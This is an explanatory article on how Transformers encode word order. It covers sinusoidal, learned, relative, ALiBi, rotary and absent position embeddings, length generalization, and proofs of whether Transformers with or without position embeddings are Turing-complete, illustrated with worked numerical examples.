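# Position embeddings and length generalization in Transformers

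## Background: word order, position embeddings and Turing completeness

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and usually predicts which token comes next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and it has since become the standard design for large language models. Earlier recurrent networks processed text one token at a time, so word order was part of the calculation. A Transformer processes all the tokens at once through an operation called attention, which by itself does not account for their order. A position embedding, which many papers call a "positional encoding", is an explicit signal that supplies this order.

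Researchers disagree on two questions about position embeddings. The first, from the theory of computation, is whether a Transformer needs them to carry out every computation that a computer program can. The second, an experimental question, is which position embedding, if any, lets a model trained on short inputs work correctly on longer ones.

### Why attention ignores order

A Transformer consists of layers, and each layer starts with one vector per token. The layer multiplies the vector of token i by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. A score then measures how well the key of token j matches the query of token i:

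sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key. Without the division by √d, scores tend to grow with d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores slow down learning. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the average of the values under those weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

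A layer runs several such calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

The indices i and j are only labels in these formulas, so the score does not depend on whether j is 2 or 200. For example, if the query of "bites" in "dog bites man" has a score of ln 2 with "dog" and 0 with both "bites" and "man", the exponentials are 2, 1 and 1, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the values of the three words are the single numbers 4, 0 and 8, the output for "bites" is 4/2 + 0/4 + 8/4 = 4. In "man bites dog", the same three terms are added in reverse order, 8/4 + 0/4 + 4/2, and the output is again 4.

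The outputs for "dog" and "man" do not change either; they only move with their words. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes this as Attn(PX) = P · Attn(X), where X holds the token vectors and P is any reordering of them. Adding more layers does not help, because the feed-forward networks process every token the same way. Without position embeddings, such a model can detect which words occur but not who bit whom.

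*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) showed that a Transformer without position embeddings gives the same output on any two inputs that contain each symbol in the same proportion, so it loses even the number of words. In "dog dog bites bites man man", for example, the exponentials add up to 8, and the output for "bites" is again (8 + 8 + 0 + 0 + 8 + 8)/8 = 4. No such network can decide whether a string has an even number of a's, since it gives the same output on "a" and "aa", but it can decide whether a string has more a's than b's, which depends only on proportions.

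### The causal mask, encoders and decoders

All of this assumes that every token attends to every other. Many Transformers restrict attention with a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In practice, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero.

The mask breaks the symmetry. In "dog bites man", "bites" can now attend only to "dog" and itself. The exponentials are 2 and 1, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the output is 8/3. In "man bites dog", "bites" can attend only to "man" and itself, the weights are equal, and the output is 4. A masked Transformer can therefore register word order without position embeddings, but it needs more than one layer to do so fully. The last token can still attend to the whole input, and in a single layer its output does not depend on the order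 of the earlier tokens. From the second layer on, its output can depend on that order, because the vectors it averages already differ according to what came before them.

Vaswani and colleagues' translation model has two stacks of layers. An encoder processes the source sentence with unmasked attention, and a decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. Each decoder layer uses masked attention over the tokens produced so far and also attends to the encoder's output. The GPT family and most current language models keep only the decoder, and put the prompt and the answer into one sequence under one causal mask. Encoder-only models such as BERT, used mainly for classification, have no causal mask. Removing their position embedding reduces the input to a bag of words, as Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization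 in Transformers*. The claim that "Transformers need position embeddings" can therefore be true of an encoder but false of a decoder.

A decoder can also generate intermediate tokens before its answer and read them back as input. These tokens are called its chain of thought, or scratchpad. To add 53726 and 1917, for instance, a model can write that 6 + 7 is 13, record the digit 3, carry the 1, and move to the next column. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of successive steps per token, and each extra token adds another pass through the layers. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the theory, concludes that such intermediate steps vastly increase what a Transformer can compute.

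### The standard position embeddings

The oldest schemes are absolute. They give each position t a vector pₜ, which the model adds to the token's own vector eₜ before the first layer, so that xₜ = eₜ + pₜ. Kazemnejad and colleagues show that each attention score in the first layer then has four parts, which compare content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position.

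Vaswani and colleagues computed pₜ from sines and cosines. For each pair of entries m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with D the length of the token vector:

pₜ = [sin(ω₀t), cos(ω₀t), sin(ω₁t), cos(ω₁t), …], with ωₘ = 10000^(−2m/D)

Li compares the pairs to clock hands that turn at different speeds. With D = 8, the four speeds are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. The fast hands distinguish neighbouring positions, the slow ones distinguish distant regions, and together they identify a position over a long range. Moving k places rotates each hand by a fixed angle, whatever the starting point. Vaswani and colleagues hoped this would make it easy for the model to learn to attend by distance, and that it might let the model handle sequences longer than those in training.

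The learned variant replaces the formula with a table that has one row per position, up to some maximum length. Training adjusts the rows like any other weights. GPT-3 and BERT work this way. Neighboring rows, such as 41 and 42, become similar only if the model learns this from the training data.

Theorists often prefer simpler signals than either. Strobl and colleagues list proofs that use the index i itself, 1/i, 1/i², or the fraction i/n, where n is the length of the input. These are also absolute embeddings, but with i/n, appending a token to the input changes the third token's position embedding.

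Relative schemes leave the token vectors alone and act inside attention, on the distance between the query at position i and the key at position j. T5, the text-to-text model that Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) presented in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, adds a learned number to each score:

sᵢⱼ + b[bucket(i − j)]

There are 32 buckets. In a causal decoder, each distance from 0 to 15 has its own bucket. Longer distances share buckets that widen logarithmically. A distance r from 16 to 127 goes to bucket 16 + ⌊16 · log(r/16) / log 8⌋, and distances of 128 or more go to the last bucket. The idea is that the difference between 2 and 3 words back matters more than the difference between 90 and 91. Each head learns its own number for each bucket, and all layers share these numbers. A single layer cannot distinguish between distances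 beyond 128, although Raffel and colleagues note that later layers can infer longer distances by combining local information.

Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, replaced the learned table with a straight line. Their scheme, ALiBi (attention with linear biases), subtracts a penalty proportional to distance:

sᵢⱼ − mₕ · (i − j), with mₕ = 2^(−8h/H) for head h of H

With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, and so on down to 1/256, and they stay fixed during training. At a distance of ten tokens, the head with the steepest slope subtracts 5 from the score, which cuts the token's unnormalized attention weight to less than 1 percent of what it would otherwise be. The head with the flattest slope subtracts only 0.04, which barely changes the weight. The model is therefore biased toward recent tokens, strongly in some heads and weakly in others.

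T5's bias and ALiBi are two choices of a function b(i, j) that the model adds to the score, and other functions are possible. Kerple, for instance, subtracts a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the distance, r₁ log(1 + r₂(i − j)), with both constants learned. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*, proposed FIRE, where a small neural network f computes the bias:

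b(i, j) = f( ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(L, i)) ), with ψ(x) = log(cx + 1)

The constants c and L are learned. A masked query never attends further back than the start of the sequence, so the fraction stays between 0 and 1 at any length.

Rotary embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*, multiplies where the others add. Take a query and a key with two entries each, and let R(φ) be rotation by the angle φ. The model rotates the query by iθ and the key by jθ, and the two rotations partly cancel in the product:

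R(iθ)qᵢ · R(jθ)kⱼ = qᵢ · R((j − i)θ)kⱼ

Suppose θ, the rotation per position, is 10 degrees, and the query and key originally point the same way, each with length 1. At positions 7 and 4, the model rotates them by 70 and 40 degrees, which leaves 30 degrees between them and a dot product of cos 30°, about 0.87. The dot product is the same at positions 107 and 104. Longer vectors are split into pairs of entries, each with its own angle θₘ = b^(−2m/d), where the base b is classically 10000. These angles follow the same pattern as the frequencies in sinusoidal embeddings. The model rotates the queries and keys in every layer but leaves the values unchanged.

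According to Su and colleagues, rotary embedding makes the link between tokens weaken with distance. Li qualifies this claim. Each pair of coordinates contributes an oscillating term, so for a given query and key a more distant token may well score higher than a nearer one. Rotary embedding is now the default. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls it the most common strategy for the usual attention variants, and Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe it as a core component of Transformers for language, vision and 3D data.

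The remaining option is NoPE ("no position embedding"), which leaves the score as sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d. A decoder can then get information about order only from the causal mask. For example, if a head spreads its weight evenly over the tokens the mask allows, a marker at the start of the input gets weight 1/t at position t, and later calculations can recover t from that weight.

We can tell from its formula whether a position embedding scheme is defined at positions that never occurred in training, but it is much harder to tell whether the trained weights work well with the values the formula gives at those positions.

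| Scheme | Beyond the training length the formula gives | What is new to the trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | nothing: the table has no such row | does not apply |
| Sinusoidal | a vector | combinations of hand positions that never occurred |
| T5 bias | the number in the last bucket | many more tokens share that number |
| ALiBi | a larger penalty | penalties beyond the trained range |
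| Rotary | a larger angle | angles that the slow pairs never reached |
| NoPE | no position signal is needed | averages over more tokens |

Li cites a calculation of how much of the rotary embedding is left untrained in Llama 2, which has 128 entries per query and was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Of those entries, 36 belong to pairs that rotate too slowly to complete a full turn within that length. A model can compute the angles of these pairs at position 10,000, but it did not learn how to use them during training.

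### Turing machines and Turing completeness

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. It has an infinite tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of states. A table of rules determines what the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. The following machine has two states and decides whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's. It starts at the left end of the string in the state "even".

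| State | Head reads a | Head reads b | Head reads a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | write b, move right, go to "odd" | move right, stay in "even" | stop and accept |
| odd | write b, move right, go to "even" | move right, stay in "odd" | stop and reject |

On "abaa" the machine passes through the states odd, odd, even and odd, then reaches the blank and rejects because the string has three a's. This machine only moves right and never uses what it writes. Turing machines get their full power from moving back over the tape, which lets them use it as unlimited working memory. As far as anyone knows, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a computer can. A consequence of this power is that some machines never stop on some inputs.

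The language a machine recognizes is the set of strings it accepts. Pérez and colleagues call a class of networks Turing-complete if its members recognize exactly the languages that Turing machines recognize. For every Turing machine, some network in the class, with its own weights, must therefore accept the same strings. A trained model with fixed weights is only one member of the class, so the class's Turing completeness does not determine how well that model will do on any particular task.

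That one network must also handle inputs of every length. As Strobl and colleagues explain, a maximum length would make every language finite, and many distinctions between easy and hard languages would disappear. The network must also be able to run forever, since some Turing machines do, so proofs of Turing completeness allow a chain of thought of unlimited length. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this chain of thought as a loop. At each step, the Transformer takes the input plus everything generated so far and outputs one more token. It accepts if it ever outputs a token reserved for acceptance.

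Definitions like these must restrict which functions can serve as embeddings. If any function were allowed, the input vectors could contain the answer to a hard problem, and the network would only have to look it up. Pérez and colleagues, who prove that Transformers with absolute position embeddings are Turing-complete, therefore require that a Turing machine can compute the token embeddings quickly.

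### Hard attention, softmax attention and precision

Proofs often replace the softmax with hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score and divides it equally among ties. For scores of 3, 3 and 1, softmax gives weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and hard attention gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Some papers instead break ties in favour of the leftmost position, which changes what the model can compute. Hard attention is useful in proofs because it can fetch one exact item from an input of any length, much as a Turing machine reads one cell.

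Softmax attention has difficulty keeping most of its weight on one token as the input grows. If the right token scores 5 points higher than all the others, it gets 60 percent of the weight among 100 tokens but only 1.5 percent among 10,000, because the 9,999 small weights add up. One remedy is to let the scores grow with the input. Jiang and colleagues multiply them by log n, where n is the number of tokens. The 5-point advantage then becomes a factor of n⁵ against n − 1 competitors, so the weight on the right token approaches 1 as the input grows. Their model is closer to practice than hard attention is, but the usual softmax formula has no log n factor.

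Precision, the number of bits used for each number inside the model, matters just as much. With fixed precision, the number of bits stays the same however long the input is. Real hardware works this way, but it prevents attention from averaging over long inputs. If the smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁰, for example, an even weight of 1/4096 on each of 4096 positions rounds to zero. Fixed precision also limits absolute embeddings. A vector of D numbers with p bits each can take at most 2^(Dp) values, so two positions in a long enough input must have the same embedding.

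Many theorists assume logarithmic precision, where the number of bits grows in proportion to log n for an input of length n. That is enough to write down any position in the input (20 bits suffice for a million positions) and to represent a weight of 1/n. With unbounded precision, a single number such as 0.1011 can store an entire tape in its digits, however long the tape grows. Pérez and colleagues assume rational numbers with unbounded precision. Strobl and colleagues are wary of this assumption because similar results for recurrent networks made those networks look more powerful in theory than they proved in practice.

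### Length generalization

Length generalization means correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. To test it, experimenters train a model only on examples up to some length L, then test it on longer ones. Studies differ in how they measure length and performance. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained on small tasks such as copying, sorting and addition with problem sizes up to 20, tested on sizes up to 40, and counted an answer as right only if all of it matched. Press and colleagues trained on passages of Wikipedia, in their first tests 512 or 1,024 tokens long, and tested on passages thousands of tokens longer. They measured perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the actual next token. Perplexity is a less strict measure because much of ordinary text is predictable from the last few words, so a model can keep its perplexity low on a long passage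 without using the beginning.

The tokens generated in a chain of thought also take up positions. A model may therefore exceed the length of its longest training sequence before it reaches the answer, even when the problem is no larger than those it was trained on.

Proofs of Turing completeness address only expressivity, which is whether some setting of a Transformer's weights can perform a task, such as deciding whether a string of any length has an even number of a's. Whether training finds such a setting depends on the data, the optimization procedure and luck, and Pérez and colleagues say that Turing completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice. Even if the trained weights work on short strings, they may fail on longer ones. Two settings can agree on every string of up to 20 symbols and disagree at 21, for example because one keeps a running count while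 the other relies on a pattern that happens to fit all the short strings. Training examples of up to 20 symbols cannot distinguish these settings, so the outcome depends on which one the model's design makes training more likely to find, and the position embedding is part of that design.

Theory can also partly answer the last question if it idealizes training. Jiang and colleagues consider a learner that, for each length i, picks a Transformer that reproduces the correct chain of thought up to that length, preferring small and simple ones. A language is length-generalizably learnable if, from some training length N₀ onward, every Transformer the learner picks is correct on inputs of all lengths. Real training uses gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to behave like this learner. The definition also sets no upper bound on N₀, so a language can satisfy it and still require longer training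 inputs than anyone would supply.

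## The case that universal computation needs position embeddings

The best-known argument that Transformers need position embeddings for universal computation comes from a 2019 paper by Pérez and colleagues. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021) later published a journal version with complete proofs, *Attention is Turing Complete*. They show that their Transformer cannot even decide whether a string has an even number of a's without position embeddings, but that for any Turing machine, there is a Transformer with position embeddings that simulates it. The conclusion has become a common belief. Li, Mao and Teng (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding*, report that researchers widely regard position embeddings as necessary for processing ordered input, although they dispute this view.

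### Without position embeddings, only proportions matter

The model in both papers has an unmasked encoder and a masked decoder, like the original translation model. The decoder starts from a fixed seed vector y₀ and generates the vectors y₁, y₂ and so on, each of which goes back into the decoder as input. The network accepts the string if any of these vectors falls in a chosen set of accepting vectors. The generated vectors therefore work as a chain of thought, which can be arbitrarily long.

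Suppose the input has A copies of the symbol a and B copies of b. Without position embeddings, all the a's enter the encoder as the same vector, so they have the same key and the same value vₐ, and likewise for the b's. Let wₐ be the weight that some query gives to each a before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. With softmax, this is the exponential of the score. The output of attention for that query is

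(A·wₐ·vₐ + B·w_b·v_b) / (A·wₐ + B·w_b)

If A and B both double, the factor of 2 cancels. For example, if wₐ = 3, w_b = 1, vₐ = 8 and v_b = 0, the output is 24/4 = 6 for "ab" and 48/8 = 6 for "aabb".

The first encoder layer therefore outputs the same vector for every a in both strings, and likewise for every b. The same argument applies to each later encoder layer. In the decoder, y₁ depends only on the seed and on attention to the encoder's output, where the factor of 2 cancels again. Then y₂ depends on y₀, y₁ and the encoder's output, all of which match. By induction, the decoder generates the same sequence for "ab" as for "aabb", however long it runs. But "ab" has an odd number of a's and "aabb" an even number, so the network must give the wrong answer for one of them.

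Pérez and colleagues call this property proportion invariance. Their proof holds for any number of layers, any scoring function, unlimited precision, and both softmax and hard attention. A longer chain of thought does not help, because the extra vectors are the same for both strings. This is a severe failure for a model of computation, because the two-state machine described earlier solves the same problem without using its tape as memory. The network also fails on the language of strings "ab", "abab", "ababab" and so on, because it cannot distinguish "ab" from "ba".

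Yet the same model can do something that no machine with a fixed number of states and no working memory can do, which is to recognize the strings with more a's than b's. The 2019 paper gives the network. It represents a by +1 and b by −1, and sets every key to zero, so that all symbols get equal weight. Attention then returns the average

(number of a's − number of b's) / n

where n is the length of the string. The average is 1/3 for "aab" and −1/3 for "abb", and the network accepts if it is positive. (The journal version mistakenly prints the parity proof again where this construction belongs.) A machine with finitely many states fails because the difference between the two counts can exceed any number that its states can record. The Transformer without position embeddings is thus neither weaker nor stronger than such machines, and it falls well short of a Turing machine.

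Proportion invariance depends on small details of the set-up. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) points out that a signal marking only the last position is enough to let such a network count symbols instead of only measuring fractions. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) defines its Transformers with an end marker, $, after every input. The marker makes up a third of "ab$" but only a fifth of "aabb$", so the two inputs no longer have the same proportions, and the proof for parity no longer works. Under unmasked attention, the order of the other symbols still has no effect. Such a model cannot distinguish "ab$" from "ba$", so it is not Turing-complete either. The negative half of the argument therefore still holds with an end marker, but it relies on order invariance instead of the stronger property of proportion invariance.

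### Why the decoder's causal mask does not help

The decoder in this model has a causal mask, which can break the symmetry between different orders of the same tokens. But the mask applies to the generated vectors, not to the input string.

The decoder receives the input string only through attention to the encoder's output, and every query attends to the whole input. Masked attention over the generated vectors may well let the decoder represent that y₁ came before y₂, but both vectors depend on the input only through the proportions of its symbols.

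The impossibility proof does not apply to a GPT-style decoder, because the prompt is under the mask. It also does not apply to some encoder-decoder models. Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020) proved in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* that a mask can replace position embeddings, but they had to extend the mask to the encoder and to the decoder's attention over the input.

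### How a Transformer with position embeddings simulates a Turing machine

To prove the positive half of the result, Pérez and colleagues construct, for any Turing machine, a Transformer that accepts the same strings. The main difficulty is simulating the tape, because a Turing machine can overwrite a cell but a Transformer cannot change a vector it has already generated.

They solve this by keeping a history of the computation instead of a copy of the tape. A history of every head move and every symbol written determines the current content of each cell, which is whatever the machine wrote there on its last visit. The decoder generates one vector yᵢ for each step i of the machine. It contains the machine's state, the symbol the head reads, and the move that brought the head to its current cell, coded as +1 for right and −1 for left.

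The proof assumes a Turing machine that starts on a blank cell, number 0, immediately to the left of the input, and first passes over the whole input from left to right. The machine moves at every step and never goes left of cell 0. Every Turing machine has an equivalent of this form. The following trivial example accepts only the string "a".

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
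| start | blank | blank | right | read |
| read | a | a | right | read |
| read | blank | blank | left | mark |
| mark | a | x | left | return |
| return | blank | blank | right | check |
| check | x | x | right | accept |

On the input "a", the machine moves past the a, turns back at the blank, replaces the a with an x, goes to cell 0, and then returns to check the x.

| Step | State | Cell | Reads | Where the Transformer gets this symbol | Writes | Moves |
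|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | blank | the seed vector | blank | +1 |
| 1 | read | 1 | a | the input | a | +1 |
| 2 | read | 2 | blank | first visit to this cell | blank | −1 |
| 3 | mark | 1 | a | written at step 1 | x | −1 |
| 4 | return | 0 | blank | written at step 0 | blank | +1 |
| 5 | check | 1 | x | written at step 3 | x | +1 |

The last row is the hardest case because the head has been in cell 1 twice before, at steps 1 and 3, and the Transformer must retrieve the x from the later visit, not the a from the earlier one.

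The position embedding that makes this possible has only four entries that are not zero:

pos(i) = [0, …, 0, 1, i, 1/i, 1/i²]

The encoder adds pos(i) to the i-th input symbol. In the decoder, the seed y₀ gets pos(1), so yᵢ gets pos(i + 1). The network uses hard attention with an unusual score, −|q · k|, which is highest when the dot product of query and key is closest to zero.

**Copying the input.** The encoder gives the input symbol at position p the key [p, −1]. A decoder vector uses its first two position entries, the constant 1 and the index j, as the query [1, j]. The dot product is p − j, which is zero only at p = j, so hard attention fetches the j-th input symbol. If j is larger than the length of the input, attention selects the last symbol and returns its position too. In the example, the query for step 2 returns position 1, and the mismatch shows that the input has ended.

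**Applying the transition rule.** The state and the symbol are both one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 in the entry for that state or symbol. A two-layer feed-forward network combines them into a longer one-hot vector with one entry for every state-symbol pair. It then multiplies this vector by a weight matrix that stores the machine's transition rules, with one row per pair. The multiplication selects the row for the current pair, which contains the next state, the symbol to write and the move. This completes the first decoder layer.

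**Computing the head's cell.** The head starts in cell 0, so its position is the sum of all its moves. The second decoder layer sets all its queries and keys to zero, so attention takes a plain average. At step 4 the moves so far are +1, +1, −1, −1 and +1. Their sum is 1, so the next cell is cell 1, but attention returns the average, 1/5. In general, if c(i) is the cell at step i, the layer computes c(i + 1)/(i + 1). It also computes c(i)/(i + 1) for the previous cell, which is why each generated vector also contains the previous move. Without the decoder's causal mask, the vectors for all earlier steps would average the same complete list of moves, and the record of where the head was at each step would be lost.

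**Finding the last visit.** The third decoder layer has to compare the next cell, c(i + 1), with the cell c(j) at every step j up to i. It has only the averages, which have different denominators, so it puts them over a common one, as in adding fractions. The query and key are

query: [c(i + 1)/(i + 1), 1/(i + 1), 1/(3(i + 1)²)]

key: [1/(j + 1), −c(j)/(j + 1), 1/(j + 1)²]

and their dot product is

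(c(i + 1) − c(j)) / ((i + 1)(j + 1)) + 1 / (3(i + 1)²(j + 1)²)

The first term is zero exactly when the head was in the same cell at step j, and the entry 1/i of the position embedding supplies the denominators that make this comparison possible. The second term comes from the entry 1/i² and breaks ties. It gets smaller as j grows, so among several visits to the same cell, the latest one has the dot product closest to zero. To find the symbol for step 5 of the example, the decoder compares cell 1 with the five cells in its history:

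| Earlier step | Cell | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2133 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.0652 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0405 |

Hard attention puts all its weight on step 3.

Pérez and colleagues prove that the tie-breaking term never causes an error. The dot product is at least 2/(3(i + 1)²) in absolute value for a step when the head was in another cell, and at most half of that for a step when it was in the correct cell.

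**Copying the symbol.** Attention returns the symbol written at the chosen step and the number of that step, which shows whether the cell is new. A new cell always lies to the right of every cell visited so far, and the dot product is then closest to zero at the immediately preceding step. At step 2 of the example, the dot products are 1.08 for step 0 and 0.27 for step 1, so attention selects step 1. The head moves at every step, so it cannot have been in the same cell one step earlier, and the cell must be new. A final feed-forward network chooses between three symbols: the input symbol if the machine is still on its first pass, a blank if the cell is new, and otherwise the symbol that attention retrieved. The chosen symbol, the new state and the last move together give yᵢ₊₁.

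The cycle repeats until a generated vector contains an accepting state, which happens at step 6 in the example. If the machine never accepts, neither does the Transformer. The construction therefore covers every language that a Turing machine recognizes, even when the machine runs forever on some strings outside the language.

### The size of the construction and its unusual parts

The network has one encoder layer and three decoder layers. For a machine with |Q| states and |Σ| symbols, each vector has 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 entries. The example machine has six states, counting "accept", and three symbols, so its vectors have 35 entries. Neither the number of layers nor the width grows with input length or running time.

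The Transformer stores the memory of the computation in the growing sequence of vectors it generates. Siegelmann and Sontag's older proof that recurrent networks are Turing-complete instead packs the whole memory into the digits of single numbers. The Transformer's decoder can output only finitely many different vectors, one for each combination of state, symbol and move, which comes to a few dozen for the example machine. A long run must therefore repeat vectors, and the position embedding allows attention to pick out one particular copy.

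The construction differs in several ways from Transformers used in practice. Pérez and colleagues allow only rational numbers, which rules out softmax and the sines and cosines of the original position embedding, and they describe hard attention as fundamental to their proof. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) also lists the score −|q · k| and the activation function among the differences. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) further objects that standard Transformers cannot represent a number that grows without limit, such as the index i, because they use layer normalization, which rescales each vector.

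The construction does not need a special score function. *Transformers and Turing Machines*, a set of lecture slides by Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), presents a version that uses the ordinary dot product, for a decoder that has the input as its prompt. The position entries are 1/(i + 1), 1, i and i². To fetch position f, the query is [f, 1] and the key at position j is [2j, −j²], so the score is 2fj − j², which is largest at j = f. For f = 3, the scores at positions 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 9 and 8. This version still needs hard attention and an index that grows without limit.

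### What remains at fixed precision

The simulation also needs more digits of precision as the run gets longer, because the index i takes more bits and the differences between scores shrink. At step 1,000, the dot products for the last two visits to a cell can differ by only about 10⁻¹⁵, and hard attention must still choose the right visit.

If a Turing machine stops within T(n) steps on every input of length n, the Transformer's bits of precision need only grow in proportion to the logarithm of T(n). Pérez and colleagues conclude from this that Transformers with this precision can recognize every language that a Turing machine decides within T(n) steps.

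The result fails at fixed precision, where a position embedding can take only finitely many values. Pérez and colleagues point out that adding the embedding to the input then amounts to using a larger alphabet. For example, two symbols and 1,000 position vectors give an alphabet of 2,000 symbols, one of which is "a with vector 17". Proportion invariance applies to this alphabet as it did to the original one, because the encoder has no other information about order.

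A long enough input must contain two positions with the same vector. If one holds an a and the other a b, swapping the two letters leaves the proportions of all 2,000 symbols unchanged, so the network gives the same output. A Turing machine can tell the two strings apart, for instance by checking whether the first of these positions holds an a. Pérez and colleagues conclude that their Transformer is not Turing-complete at fixed precision, even with position embeddings. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* for a single fixed-precision Transformer with a causal mask and rotary embedding, where rounding makes the rotations periodic.

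## The case that a mask or a moving window is enough

The impossibility proof of Pérez and colleagues depends on every query attending to the whole input. If a mask hides later tokens, or if the model attends only to a window that moves forward as it generates, the set of visible tokens changes at each step, and a network can use that change to determine token order. Proofs from 2020, 2023 and 2026 use this to show that Transformers without position embeddings can simulate Turing machines.

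### How a causal mask reveals position

A head that spreads its weight evenly over the tokens the mask allows gives the first token a weight of 1/t at position t. If that token is a special start token with value 1, and every other token has value 0, the head outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 at the first four positions, whatever the words are. Without the mask, the head would average over all n tokens and output 1/n at every position, which gives the length of the input but not the position within it.

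Kazemnejad and colleagues turn this idea into two theorems about decoders without position embeddings. The first theorem is that a decoder's first layer can recover each token's absolute position. In the proof, one entry of every token's vector is 1, and a second entry is 1 for the start token and 0 for all others. The keys copy the first entry, so they are all equal, and softmax gives equal weight to every visible token whatever the query is. The values copy the second entry, so their average at position t is 1/t. The head writes this average into a third entry, and the feed-forward network converts it into t.

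The second theorem states that later layers can use these positions to attend by distance. A layer can build the query [1, −t] at position t and the key [i, 1] at position i. Their dot product is i − t, which is minus the distance between the two tokens. The other entries of the query and key still measure how well the contents match, so the full score is

(match of contents) − (t − i)

This is the score of an ALiBi head with a slope of 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues add that the first layer can write other functions of the position, which allows other relative schemes. For instance, if it writes the sine and cosine of ωt, the dot product of the pairs at positions t and i is cos(ω(t − i)), which oscillates with distance as in a rotary embedding.

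Both theorems need the start token. In the string "aaa" without one, all three vectors are equal, and any average of equal vectors is that same vector. This holds at every position and in every layer, so the model cannot distinguish the first a from the third, or "a" from "aa". Kazemnejad and colleagues do not consider this a problem in practice, because the instructions at the beginning of a prompt can serve the same purpose as the start token.

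Converting 1/t into t is a more serious limit. The usual feed-forward network with ReLU units computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces. The piece nearest to zero has to cover 1/t for all large t, but its values stay bounded there while t grows without limit. One network can therefore recover positions only up to some maximum length, and longer inputs require a wider network. These theorems do not establish Turing completeness, because that requires a single network for inputs of every length. A proof of Turing completeness has to use 1/t directly or do without positions.

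Models without a causal mask cannot get positions this way. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. It assumes that positions come from an outside source, and contrasts this with work on causally masked Transformers that infer positions themselves.

### Recovering each symbol from its share of the input

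Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid positions. They prove that Transformers can simulate recurrent networks, which Siegelmann and Sontag had already shown to be Turing-complete. A recurrent network reads one symbol per step and updates a vector called its hidden state:

hₜ = g(W_h hₜ₋₁ + W_x xₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the vector for the t-th symbol and g is a feed-forward network. A decoder can easily perform this update, because its output becomes its input at the next step and its feed-forward network can compute g. Supplying xₜ is harder, because a Transformer receives all the symbols at once.

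With position embeddings, the decoder can look up the right symbol by its index, as in the construction of Pérez and colleagues. For their first theorem, Bhattamishra and colleagues use this lookup to give a shorter proof that Transformers with position embeddings are Turing-complete. Their network needs only one encoder layer and one decoder layer.

Their second theorem removes the position embeddings and extends the mask to the input. At step t, the decoder can attend only to input symbols 0 through t. The input starts with #, which is symbol 0 and occurs nowhere else, and ends with $.

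The first decoder layer gives equal weight to all visible symbols, so attention returns the share of each symbol in the input so far. The vector from the previous step contains the previous shares, which the feed-forward network subtracts from the new ones, replacing negative results with zero. For the input "aab", the shares change as follows.

| Step | New symbol | Share of # | Share of a | Share of b | Share that rises |
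|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | # | 1 | 0 | 0 | #, by 1 |
| 1 | a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | a, by 1/2 |
| 2 | a | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | a, by 1/6 |
| 3 | b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | b, by 1/4 |

Only the share of the newest symbol ever rises. If that symbol occurred k times among the t symbols before it, its share goes from k/t to (k + 1)/(t + 1), a change of

(t − k) / (t(t + 1))

This is positive because one of the t earlier symbols is #, so k is always less than t. Every other symbol keeps its count while the total grows, so its share falls or stays at zero. The start symbol is needed for repeated letters. Without it, the share of a in "aa" would be 1 at both steps, so the second a would not change any share.

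The second decoder layer uses the rises as its query. At step 2, the query has 1/6 in the entry for a and zero in the others. The key of each input symbol is a one-hot vector, so both a's score 1/6 and # scores 0. Hard attention divides its weight equally between the two a's. Both have the same value vector, so their average is the vector for a. The decoder thus recovers the second symbol, which is the recurrent network's input xₜ, without computing its position.

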